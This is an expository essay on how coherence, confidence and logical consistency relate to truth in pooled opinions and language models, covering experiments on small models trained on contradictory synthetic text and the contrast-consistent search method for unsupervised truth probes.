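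Researchers who combine expert forecasts have long dealt with this problem. Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, warn that the pooled judgments of experts who assess different events will probably be incoherent. They replace these judgments with the closest coherent probabilities, usually by minimising the sum of the squared changes.

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give an example. Alice assigns 0.75 to *p* and 0.20 to *q*. Bob assigns 0.60 to *p* and 0.40 to "*p* and *q*". Chris assigns 0 to both *q* and "*p* and *q*". Each judge is coherent, but their averages for *q* (0.10) and "*p* and *q*" (0.20) are not. The closest coherent probabilities are 0.15 for both, with *p* still at its average of 0.675. The calculation uses only the judges' opinions and the rules of logic, so it would give 0.15 whether *q* was true or false.

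If the experts are all coherent and answer the same questions, the closest coherent answer is their average, so applying this method to average opinion would change nothing.

When experts skip questions, the combined probabilities can depend on which ones they skip. The blog post *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) gives an example with three possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Amira gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Benito gives the first two 0.2 and 0.6, which commits him to 0.2 for the third. The combined probability of the third possibility is 0.15 if Benito states that last number and 0.125 if he doesn't, although his opinion is the same. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, says that the few existing methods for such cases have undesirable features. This problem arises constantly when a model is trained on text,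 since almost every writer is silent about almost every statement.

### Adding a demand for confidence

Requiring confidence as well as coherence can exclude average opinion. A simple version gives each probability *x* a penalty of *x*(1 − *x*), which is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1. The shares of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 each receive a penalty of 2/9, for a total of 2/3.

Only consistent combinations of true and false have no penalty under either requirement. This follows from de Finetti's theorem, which says that coherent probabilities are weighted averages of consistent combinations, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. If a weighted average is 1, every combination with any weight must have a 1 in that place, and the same applies to 0. So if all the probabilities are 0 or 1, only one combination has any weight, and the probabilities are equal to it.

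In the historians' example, that leaves four possibilities. Three are the views of A, B and C, and the fourth is that the railway came late but the bridge opened before 1900. At most one of the historians is right about everything, but all three views have a penalty of zero. Requiring confidence means that the learned variable matches the complete view of a single camp, or a view that nobody holds, instead of a compromise between the camps.

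Contrast-consistent search also combines consistency with confidence, but it checks consistency only between a statement and its negation. Theorems show that features unrelated to truth can satisfy its loss function.

The confidence requirement also penalises justified uncertainty. In the earlier bridge example, a careful Bayesian who had heard both groups of residents would give "The bridge opened before 1900" a probability of 0.49, which would receive nearly the maximum penalty. A model could avoid this penalty by becoming certain without any new evidence.

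A variable that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 perfectly satisfies the rules for negation, paraphrase and entailment. A search that relied on those rules alone could therefore return this variable, even though it contains no information about which statements are true.

### Counting the survivors

The number of consistent combinations shows how much the logical rules exclude. Statements are independent if the truth of any one places no logical limit on the others. Wenmackers and colleagues note that *n* independent statements allow 2ⁿ combinations, so ten allow 1,024.

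Suppose researchers add a negation and a paraphrase for each of the ten statements. There are now 30 sentences and more than a billion ways to mark them true or false. The negation and paraphrase rules reject all but 1,024 of these, one for each way to mark the original ten, because marking a statement also settles its negation and paraphrase. The rules therefore exclude every view that treats two versions of the same claim inconsistently, but they don't exclude any combination of answers to the original ten.

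Entailments can rule out some of those views. If *p* entails *q*, only three of the four combinations of truth values are consistent. A long chain of entailments rules out far more. Ten statements of the form "The bridge opened before 1810", "The bridge opened before 1820" and so on up to 1900 have 1,024 combinations, but each statement entails all the later ones, so only 11 are consistent. In these, the bridge opened before 1810, in one of the nine decades that follow, or in 1900 or later. Choosing among the 11 still requires evidence about the bridge.

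Entailments can also rule out a variable that reverses every truth value, which negations cannot. If the statements are independent of each other, the reversed variable is just as consistent as the truth. In the chain of dates, it is usually inconsistent. If the bridge opened in 1855, the reversed variable would label "the bridge opened before 1850" true and "the bridge opened before 1860" false, even though the first statement entails the second.

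Anchors, whose truth values come from something other than testimony, further reduce the number of possible combinations. If researchers know the truth of *k* of the *n* independent statements, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations remain. Three anchors among ten statements leave 128, only one of which is entirely true. Choosing one at random would get half of the seven unanchored statements right on average, which is no better than guessing each one separately.

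Anchors are much more powerful when statements are logically connected. In the chain of dates, two anchors can settle all ten statements. If a photograph from 1850 shows no bridge and one from 1859 shows people crossing it, the first statements are false and all those from "before 1860" onwards are true. Entailments are therefore most valuable in a system that already has some reliable facts and can infer others from them.

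Most connections between real claims are looser than those between dates. A study showing no benefit from teaching to learning styles counts against the claim that such teaching helps, but a believer can stay consistent by replying that the teachers matched the styles badly. The believer rejects a supporting assumption, just as author B rejects "*p* implies *q*" to avoid accepting *q*. List and Pettit similarly observe that one person's premise may be another's conclusion.

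Every surviving combination could be someone's beliefs. Suppose a consistent person S has an opinion on every statement, rejects the denial of any statement they accept, treats paraphrases alike and accepts whatever follows from their opinions. A variable that is 1 for each statement S believes and 0 for the rest then passes all three tests. It also passes the confidence test because it contains only 1s and 0s, and it passes the anchor tests if S accepts the measurements that serve as anchors. The variable can therefore meet every requirement even if S is badly wrong about other things.

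A real person would probably fail some test of consistency. People contradict themselves, and most have no opinion about many questions. Someone who has no opinion on whether the bridge opened before 1900 would accept neither the statement nor its denial, which breaks the negation rule. List and Pettit also acknowledge that full rationality is a demanding assumption that people seldom meet. A large enough set of tests might therefore exclude every actual person. But a language model could represent a more consistent character, such as a typical believer in a doctrine, whose answers follow from a few principles.

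A version of this problem arises in the coherence theory of truth, which defines truth as fitting with a certain body of statements. In some early forms of the theory, fitting meant only being consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* considers that unsatisfactory because two statements can each be consistent with the same body of beliefs but contradict one another. Bertrand Russell made a similar objection, which The Philosophers' Magazine calls the "Bishop Stubbs objection". Bishop Stubbs died of natural causes, but a consistent story could say that he was hanged for murder.

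Defenders of logical methods can answer that these counts include every conceivable view, while a trained network may represent only a few of them. Burns and colleagues argue similarly that few features of a language model are likely to share the structure of truth. If the truth were the only consistent view a network represented clearly, a search for consistency would find it. Logic alone cannot show whether this is so, and there is reason to doubt it, because representing what different kinds of people believe also helps a model predict text. Whether the search finds the truth depends on which consistent views a particular model contains and how easy each is to find.

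### What coherence guarantees about accuracy

For any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every possible world, and finding it doesn't require knowing the truth.

Joyce illustrates it with the Brier score, a penalty that averages the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth. Suppose someone gives *X* a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.2. If *X* is true, the penalty is [(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.2)²]/2, or 0.10. The nearest coherent pair, 0.7 and 0.3, has a lower penalty whether *X* is true or false.

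| Probabilities for *X* and its negation | Penalty if *X* is true | Penalty if *X* is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

The possible truths are the corners of the coherent region, and the incoherent pair of probabilities lies outside it. Moving the pair to the nearest point in the region brings it closer to every corner, including the one that is the actual truth.

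The same thing happens with entailments. Predd, Osherson and colleagues compare two forecasts for a pair of events in which the first entails the second. Applied to the bridge, the first forecast gives "before 1900" a probability of 0.6 and "before 1950" 0.9. The second gives them 0.95 and 0.55, which is incoherent. The coherent forecast has the lower total squared error in every possible case. The totals are 0.17 against 0.205 if both statements are true, 0.37 against 1.105 if only "before 1950" is true, and 1.17 against 1.205 if neither is.

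Joyce proved the result for measures of accuracy that satisfy several conditions. Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved it for every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if people minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the probabilities they hold. For example, someone who believes an event has a 0.6 chance expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 0.6 and 0.2425 if they report 0.65.

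*Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) explains that de Finetti also described coherence in terms of bets, where coherent prices can never add up to a certain loss. Suppose the incoherent forecaster uses the probabilities 0.95 and 0.55 as fair prices for bets that pay 1. The forecaster would buy a bet on "before 1900" for 0.95 and sell one on "before 1950" for 0.55, at a net cost of 0.40. Whenever the first bet pays out, the forecaster owes the same amount on the second, so the forecaster can never recover the 0.40.

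In the second half of the accuracy theorem, Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved that if a set of probabilities is coherent, no other set is more accurate in every possible world. For any two different coherent sets, each is more accurate than the other in some possible world. Logic alone therefore cannot show which set is better, because that requires information about the actual world.

The guaranteed improvement can also be tiny. Suppose a model gives the 10 per cent brain myth a probability of 0.95 and its denial 0.15. The nearest coherent pair is 0.90 and 0.10. Since the myth is false, moving to that pair lowers the penalty from 0.8125 to 0.81. For a statement and its negation, the improvement equals half the squared distance between the old pair and the new one, so it is very small when the model is already almost coherent, however wrong the model is.

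Making a model's probabilities coherent can make some of them less accurate. Suppose *X* is true and a model gives it a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.4. The nearest coherent pair is 0.75 and 0.25. The average squared error falls from 0.085 to 0.0625, but the probability of *X* moves further from the truth. Researchers who scored only *X*, and not its negation, would see the model get worse.

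The guarantee applies only to some coherent probabilities, such as the nearest ones. If *X* is true, moving from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0 and 1 produces a coherent pair but raises the penalty from 0.10 to 1. Requiring confidence makes this kind of risk unavoidable. In Joyce's example, rounding 0.7 and 0.3 to 1 and 0 reduces the penalty to zero if *X* is true but raises it from 0.49 to 1 if *X* is false. Osherson and Vardi's method instead makes the smallest possible change, and in their experiments it improved the accuracy of real panels of forecasters.

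The smallest change that makes a set of probabilities coherent can move a well-supported one in the wrong direction. Meacham's *Can All-Accuracy Accounts Justify Evidential Norms?* discusses a worry, raised by Easwaran and Fitelson in 2012, that arguments based only on accuracy may not account for what the evidence supports. Suppose good weather records put the chance of rain at 0.2, and a forecaster gives rain 0.2 but carelessly gives no rain 0.7. The sensible correction is to keep 0.2 and change 0.7 to 0.8. The nearest coherent pair is 0.25 and 0.75, which alters the number that was right. If it rains, the sensible correction has a higher inaccuracy penalty than the original, 0.64 against 0.565, so it isn't among the pairs that beat the original in every world. To make that correction, the forecaster has to remember which number came from the weather records.

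## Models trained from scratch on contradictory text

Many different views can each be logically consistent, and which one a network represents depends on its training text. This is hard to study in large models because nobody knows everything in their training data or which parts are true. Several researchers have therefore written their own corpora and trained small models on them from random weights. They know the right answer to every question and how often each simulated author gave a wrong one.

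Most of these experiments train models only to predict text, with no consistency constraint, so they test whether learning to predict contradictory text is enough to make a model favour the truth. One study adds a second stage of training that makes the model's judgments more consistent.

### Random errors and false rules

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, wrote a corpus of 5,000 mathematics problems covering arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one, so a model can't identify the correct solution by its frequency or style. Versions of the corpus differ only in the kind of error. For the problem "Expand and simplify 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*", the correct answer is 2*x* + 15.

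- With *random errors*, the wrong solution contains an arbitrary slip in one step and might end in 2*x* + 11.
- With a *false rule*, all the wrong solutions to problems of one type make the same mistake. If the rule is that *a*(*b* + *c*) equals *ab* + *c*, the wrong solution here ends in 2*x* + 5.

Krestnikov calls errors that follow a rule "coherent", which here means only that they are predictable. The rule above is logically inconsistent, since it makes 3 × (2 + 5) equal 11 and 3 × (5 + 2) equal 17.

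The experiment came from an idea about compression. A model can store correct mathematics as a few rules but has to memorise random errors one by one, so correct solutions should be easier to learn. A false rule can be as short as a true one, so it should be just as easy to learn. Bengio and colleagues rely on a related idea when they give shorter accounts of the world a higher prior probability.

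To measure what a model has learned, Krestnikov lists every wrong solution that the error generator could have written for a problem and computes

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + the total probability of all the wrong solutions].

Half of the solutions in the corpus are correct, so a model that only matched frequencies would score 50 per cent. The table also gives pair accuracy, a more common measure. This is the percentage of problems on which the model gives the correct solution a higher average probability per token than one particular wrong solution. All figures are averages over four training runs.

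| Parameters (weights) | Share, random errors | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution gets 59.0 per cent of the probability when the errors are random and 48.8 per cent when they follow a false rule. The second figure is just below 50 because wrong solutions under the false rule are slightly shorter on average, which makes them more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the correct solution's share is 49.3 per cent.

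The smaller models show no preference for correct solutions on this corpus, but their low shares do not mean they favour errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a similar corpus without errors, the smallest still gave 36 per cent of the probability to wrong solutions it had never seen, while the largest gave them 0.3 per cent. The smaller models' poor mathematics could therefore hide a weak preference for correct solutions. On another corpus, where correct and wrong solutions belong to different problems, models with at least 12 million parameters showed a preference against random errors, which reached 59.4 per cent at 86 million.

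The two kinds of error also have different effects when correct solutions are in the minority. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct one 20 per cent, but the largest models gave it 36 per cent. When the errors followed a false rule, the models favoured the more common answer. The smallest models favoured the false answer in 72 per cent of pairs when the rule supplied 60 per cent of the solutions, and in 90 per cent of pairs when it supplied 80 per cent. A popular misconception resembles the false rule more than the random errors, because the people who hold it all make the same mistake.

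### Why pair accuracy overstates the effect

Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, and so gives half its probability to the correct solution and half to the wrong ones. On average, a problem in the main corpus has 12 possible wrong solutions. If the model has not memorised which of them appeared, it might divide the wrong half equally and give each about 4 per cent. The correct solution would then be about twelve times as probable as any single wrong one, and pair accuracy would be 100 per cent even though the model does not favour correct solutions over wrong ones overall.

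By this measure, the largest models are 37.4 points above chance, compared with 9.0 points for the share. With a false rule, each problem has only one wrong solution, so there is nothing to divide and pair accuracy is a fair measure.

The same arithmetic lets a model give better answers than any of the people it imitates. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created 100 simulated experts who each knew 20 per cent of a set of invented facts and made their own errors about the rest. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on paragraphs by these experts. When the model always gave its most probable answer, it was right more than 80 per cent of the time. When it sampled answers according to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to 20 per cent. The model had learned how often each answer occurs, and the true answer was usually the most common because the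 experts made different errors. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, had earlier used this method to get a chess model to play better, in some cases, than every player in its training data.

Reading off the most probable answer therefore works as a vote, so it cannot correct an error that most people share.

### Which errors a model learns to discount

The first version of Krestnikov's paper claimed that models favour the truth more strongly as the false alternative becomes harder to compress. Two experiments seemed to support this. The latest version withdraws both as evidence and presents them as negative controls, tests that show how a measure can rise when what it is meant to track has not changed.

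One of these experiments used several false rules and chose one at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47 to 79 per cent, while the share stayed at 48 per cent. With ten rules, pair accuracy was 90 per cent and the share fell to 39 per cent. The extra rules only split the wrong half of the probability into more parts.

The other used a single rule, which added an offset from a fixed table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers to a product, so a longer table made the rule longer to describe. As the table grew, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent when measured against only the one wrong answer in the corpus, but fell from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent when measured against all the wrong answers the table allowed. Models that had not learned the table spread their probability across its entries.

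A further experiment avoided this issue by scoring every model against the same list of about 17 wrong answers per problem and changing only how the corpus picked one of them. In the "learnable" version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten offsets was added to the correct answer. If the digit 3 means "add 7", the corpus gives 23 × 14 as 329 instead of 322. Other versions used the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, or a sum of all the numbers in the problem, which no model learned. The table shows the results for models with 474 million parameters.

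| How the corpus picks the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a sum of all the numbers (never learned) | 54.8% |
| By three digits | 48.8% |
| By two digits | 49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.4% |

The score for the correct answer thus falls from about 5 points above the frequency-matching score to 7 points below it. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar figures for the random and one-digit versions. The sum of all the numbers determines the wrong answer just as strictly as one digit does, so the result depends on whether the model can predict the error from the problem.

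When compared only with the wrong answer determined by the digit, the correct answer still wins, with 65 per cent. The low overall share of 43.4 per cent may mean that these models were less sure of the mathematics. It is also harder to interpret because the random and one-digit corpora contained different problems. The experiment gives good evidence that predictable errors remove the advantage of correct answers, but not that models come to favour the errors.

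Predictability alone does not explain one result. When the table of offsets has only one entry, the corpus adds the same number to the first product in every problem. This single false rule is perfectly predictable, yet the correct answer gets 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million. The rule makes one multiplication wrong and leaves the rest of the solution correct, which may matter, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

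Two smaller experiments bear directly on logical consistency. In one, the false rules contradicted each other, because every addition came out one too high and every subtraction two too low. Under these rules 5 + 3 is 9, but 9 − 3 is 4. Pair accuracy was 49 per cent, so the contradictory rules did as well as the true ones. In the other, Krestnikov expanded the corpus with checks that linked one kind of task to another. Pair accuracy against a false rule rose from 47 to 71 per cent in the smallest models and from 51 to 61 per cent in the largest. Krestnikov did not measure the share for this corpus, so the rise may be another artefact. If it is real, contradictions between topics help only when the text connects those topics.

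### A consistently altered Wikipedia

To test whether the result holds for ordinary prose, Krestnikov mixed 20,000 paragraphs from English Wikipedia with an equal number of altered copies. In one version, software replaced each name or number with a random one of the same type. In the other, it made the same substitutions throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo".

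After training on text in which half the paragraphs had consistent substitutions, models favoured the original of a new paragraph over its altered copy in 46 to 49 per cent of pairs. The altered half described a world as coherent as the real one. With random substitutions, models favoured the original in about 70 per cent of pairs, but this figure is uninformative because a model that only matched frequencies would favour the original in nearly every pair. A paragraph typically has eight names or numbers to replace, so it has a great many possible wrong versions.

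Renaming everything consistently preserves every negation, paraphrase and entailment, so telling the two versions apart requires something outside the text, such as a map or a visit to Paris.

### Simulated authors with consistent beliefs

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors who were each consistent but disagreed with one another. Each author ranked some or all of 200 objects, which we can think of as tennis players ordered by height. The authors used a tiny artificial language that let them say only that one player was taller or shorter than another. Their texts included simple arguments, such as "2 is taller than 1, 1 is taller than 9, so 2 is taller than 9".

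Each society produced 101,000 texts, and Betz and Richardson trained a new model on each collection. To test what a model had learned, they hid the word "taller" or "shorter" in a sentence and recorded the probability that the model gave to each word. These probabilities were close to the share of authors who accepted the sentence when most authors had expressed a view on it, but less close when many had not. Without further training, the models had therefore learned an assertion variable.

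Some models broke the rule of transitivity (if A is taller than B and B than C, then A is taller than C) in up to one in five test cases. Societies whose pooled opinions contained more violations tended to produce models with more violations (correlation 0.54). Betz and Richardson attribute this to the discursive dilemma, in which consistent people produce inconsistent majority verdicts.

However, their test is stricter than coherence. Suppose three authors rank three players from tallest to shortest as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two of the three authors accept each of the statements "1 is taller than 2", "2 is taller than 3" and "3 is taller than 1", which cannot all be true. These shares of 2/3 are coherent, like the three historians' shares, but the test counts a violation whenever the two lowest of three such probabilities add up to more than 1, as they do here. The test therefore penalises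 some coherent probabilities, and a model can pass it by moving away from average opinion and towards one ranking.

In the second stage, each model trained on its own output. At each of 600 steps, Betz and Richardson prompted the model with sentences to which it assigned a high probability and let it continue. They kept the sentences from the texts to which the model assigned the highest probability, and trained it to fill in the relation in those sentences. Since the model had learned to write arguments, it often derived consequences of its earlier sentences, including some to which it had assigned a low probability. Training on those consequences changed the probabilities it assigned.

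In societies of 15 authors who disagreed strongly and did not state everything they believed, the method reduced consistency violations from about 15 per cent to under 4 per cent. More training on the authors' own texts had no comparable effect. The models also changed less and less as training went on. Their confidence usually fell at first and then recovered, and some ended up more confident than the authors' votes justified.

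The experiment shows that a model can learn to reason its way to more consistent judgments, but not whether its final judgments are closer to the truth, because the simulated world contained no true ranking. Betz and Richardson acknowledge this and suggest adding one. Without it, their description of the final beliefs as "epistemically superior" can refer only to consistency and confidence. In the example with three players, a model can become consistent by adopting any of the three authors' rankings, and its own writing contains no new evidence about anyone's height. If those three authors had measured the players with some error, making the judgments consistent could have cancelled some mistakes, as in the bridge example.

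### A truth feature that comes from memory

A truth variable could also come from something other than consistency. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models learn to separate true from false statements because true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore predict the next one better.

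One test used a corpus in which every text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In 99 per cent of the texts both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. After a wrong first attribute, a model should therefore predict that the second is random too. Using this pattern reduces prediction loss by at most one bit per text, when half the texts are false, and by only about 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are true.

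Even that small benefit was enough for a one-layer model to learn to distinguish true texts from false ones. The model memorised nearly all the correct pairs within 1,000 training batches, and for a long time afterwards it confidently predicted the correct attribute even in false texts. At around 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly tell true texts from false ones, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident after a false beginning.

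The calculation behind this feature is simple enough to follow:

1. The model combines the vectors for the first subject and its attribute.
2. Training has made the vectors of a subject and its correct attribute point in nearly opposite directions, so a correct pair almost cancels out and a wrong pair leaves a large remainder.
3. The model then rescales the result to a standard length. After a correct pair, this amplifies the signal for the second attribute and produces a confident prediction. After a wrong pair, the remainder takes up much of the length and the prediction is more spread out.

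The feature thus measures whether a statement matches what the model has memorised. It did not appear when every text was true, so it needs some false text to form. It does not need logic, because it formed on a corpus with no negations or entailments.

The "true" attribute here is the one that most often follows a subject. If most texts paired "share of the brain in use" with "10 per cent", the same mechanism would mark this myth as true and treat a correction as a sign of an unreliable text. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the notion of truth found in large models as agreement with the majority of training examples.

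Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 annotated articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike was called off would contain a "certainly false" event, so these figures are weak evidence that unreliable claims appear together.

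### Truthfulness as membership of a group

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that a model's truthfulness may come from what it learns about the writers of its training text. No writer is right about everything, but reliable writers may share a similar style and similar beliefs. A model could learn to recognise this group as a persona and then expect its members to be right about new subjects too.

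The experimenters built an artificial corpus in which each simulated author wrote equations with made-up operators. Each operator had two meanings. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 gave 5 if it meant addition and 1 if it meant subtraction. The experimenters chose one meaning of each operator at random and called it true. In one version of the corpus, some authors used the true meaning at least 80 per cent of the time for every operator, and others used it at most 20 per cent of the time. In the other version, each author was reliable about different operators, so no group was generally truthful.

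Joshi and colleagues then tested the model's predictions for authors on an operator that those authors had never used in training. Where a truthful group existed, the model predicted true answers for an author who had been right about the other three operators and false answers for an unreliable author. Where there was no such group, it gave false answers for the most truthful author, because the most similar author in the training data had been wrong about that operator.

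Before the model answered, linear probes could recover the true result in 92 to 100 per cent of cases and the false result in 79 to 96 per cent, whoever the author was. Probes for the result of an unrelated operation did much worse. The model apparently computed each group's answer and then produced the one that matched the author.

Joshi and colleagues' false meanings are regular, like Krestnikov's false rules, and the model learned them alongside the true ones. In the four-token corpus, false attributes were random and there was only one answer per subject to memorise. Since the experimenters assigned the label "true" at random, swapping it with "false" would make no difference to the model. Its activations can show which group an author belongs to, but someone outside the model has to specify which group is right.

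### From small corpora to large models

Krestnikov's false rules are a counterexample to the idea that predicting contradictory text always favours the truth, and the four-token corpus shows that a linear truth feature can form without any logical relations between statements. Both results come from small artificial corpora, so they can't show how much of the error in real text is random and how much is shared.

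Small models also lack abilities that might change the result. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models never produced a correct answer to a multi-step arithmetic problem when they had to generate it themselves, so they were unlikely to detect that a rule gives both 11 and 17 for the same product. Real text also uses multiplication in prices, recipes and computer programs, all of which would conflict with a false rule. A large model trained on such text would encounter more contradictions and be better able to detect them.

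Experiments on larger models support parts of both accounts of where truth features come from. In Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Ravfogel and colleagues found that placing two false sentences before a statement, instead of two true ones, made the correct ending 4.55 times less probable. Shifting the activations in the direction that separates true from false sentences tended to raise the probability again. The model therefore uses something like the learned feature, though the mechanism may be different.

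Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early chatbot-style model, on correct answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 per cent. Training on false answers lowered it to 10 per cent, so the model could adopt either persona. Some of the gain may come from the test itself, because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often right. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, which is within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31 per cent.

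Agreement between sources also appears to affect which ones a large model treats as reliable. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, gave Llama 2 7B conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. When a newspaper-style text and a novel-style text disagreed, the model favoured the newspaper's version 64 per cent of the time. The researchers then invented two groups of newspapers and added neutral texts that mostly supported one group. The model also favoured that group's claims about other people, for whom there was no supporting text. Favouring sources that others support is sensible if the majority is usually right, but it would also lead a model to favour sources that repeat a common misconception.

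Expertise can counteract a shared error if the people who know a subject write most about it. Abreu and colleagues simulated this by having experts write less often about facts outside their own fields. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even though each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts. Expertise would not correct the belief in learning styles, which is common even among people trained in neuroscience.

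More training does not reliably make models judge by truth rather than plausibility either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests whether models follow what is true or what sounds true. It prompts them with examples that are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", then tests them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between following truth and following plausibility instead of improving steadily. A model can evidently contain a feature for each, and obvious examples do not determine which one it will use.

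## Contrast-consistent search: finding a truth direction from negations alone

If a trained model contains features for both truth and plausibility, researchers need a way to find the truth feature. A probe trained on human labels can reproduce human mistakes, so Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to work without labels. CCS relies on one logical rule, negation consistency.

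Collin Burns explained the motive in an essay, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022). Burns argued that methods without human labels scale better than supervised ones and might recover an AI system's beliefs even when those beliefs go beyond human knowledge. But the model has learned from human text, so human opinions may be among the features the probe can find.

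### How the method works

CCS needs a list of yes-or-no questions and a trained model, whose weights stay fixed. It has five steps:

1. *Build contrast pairs.* Complete each question *q* with both answers. "Do people use only 10 per cent of their brains? Yes" is *x*⁺, and the same question followed by "No" is *x*⁻. One of the two is right.
2. *Record the activations.* Run both texts through the model and save the activations at the last token, φ(*x*⁺) and φ(*x*⁻).
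3. *Normalise the two halves separately.* Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" vector, and the average of all the "No" activations from each "No" vector.
4. *Fit a linear probe.* Adjust its weights to minimise a penalty, or loss, on the two probabilities it gives for each pair, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text.
5. *Answer the questions.* Average *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁻, and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

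Without the third step, the probe could give a probability of 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No". Those probabilities obey the negation rule, but the probe would answer "yes" to everything. After the subtraction, the "Yes" and "No" vectors have the same average, so a linear probe can no longer separate them by their last word alone.

The loss for one pair is

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

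The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when at least one of the probabilities is zero. CCS averages the sum of these losses over all pairs. Because the result depends on the probe's random starting weights, Burns and colleagues ran the search ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
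|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row could be an assertion variable for a question to which 60 per cent of people would answer "yes" and 40 per cent "no". It is coherent but has a higher loss than the incoherent pair above it, because the confidence term outweighs the consistency term. CCS therefore pushes a probe away from the average opinion.

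CCS does not push the probe away from the majority opinion. A probe that reported what most people believe would have no loss, since rounding 0.6 and 0.4 to the majority's answer gives 1 and 0. Contradictions like those in the three historians' majority verdicts would not add to the loss, because CCS compares each answer only with its own denial.

### Deciding which side means "true"

The last two rows of the table have the same loss, so a probe that gets every question right scores no better than one that gets every question wrong. CCS therefore sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy for both ways of labeling the groups and reported the higher figure, which uses a little information from the correct answers.

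They also proposed using conjunctions to tell which group is true without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "Paris is in Japan" in the other. One of these must be false, so "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Japan" is false too, and the group it falls into is the false one. Replacing "and" with "or" gives a sentence that must be true. This works only if the model can evaluate compound sentences. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions this way in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

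Conjunctions can expose a probe that reverses every truth value, but not one that follows a consistent person's mistaken beliefs.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all from 2022 or earlier, on ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a review was positive, identifying a text's topic, choosing the more plausible ending to a story and answering questions about a passage. The table shows average accuracy and how much accuracy varied with the wording of the prompt. The averages exclude the model T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

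| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| The same, calibrated | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Probe trained on labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

Calibration corrects a model's general bias towards one answer by moving the threshold until half its answers fall on each side. On average, CCS was 4 points more accurate than the calibrated answers and about half as sensitive to wording. Much of the accuracy gain came from T5, whose accuracy rose from 58.8 to 71.5 per cent. On RoBERTa, CCS was 2 points less accurate than calibration.

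Two further results suggested that CCS had found something general. A probe fitted only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes fitted on each dataset separately. CCS also classified reviews with 93.7 per cent accuracy in a set-up designed to make the outputs of the model DeBERTa uninformative, where the outputs themselves were 71.6 per cent accurate.

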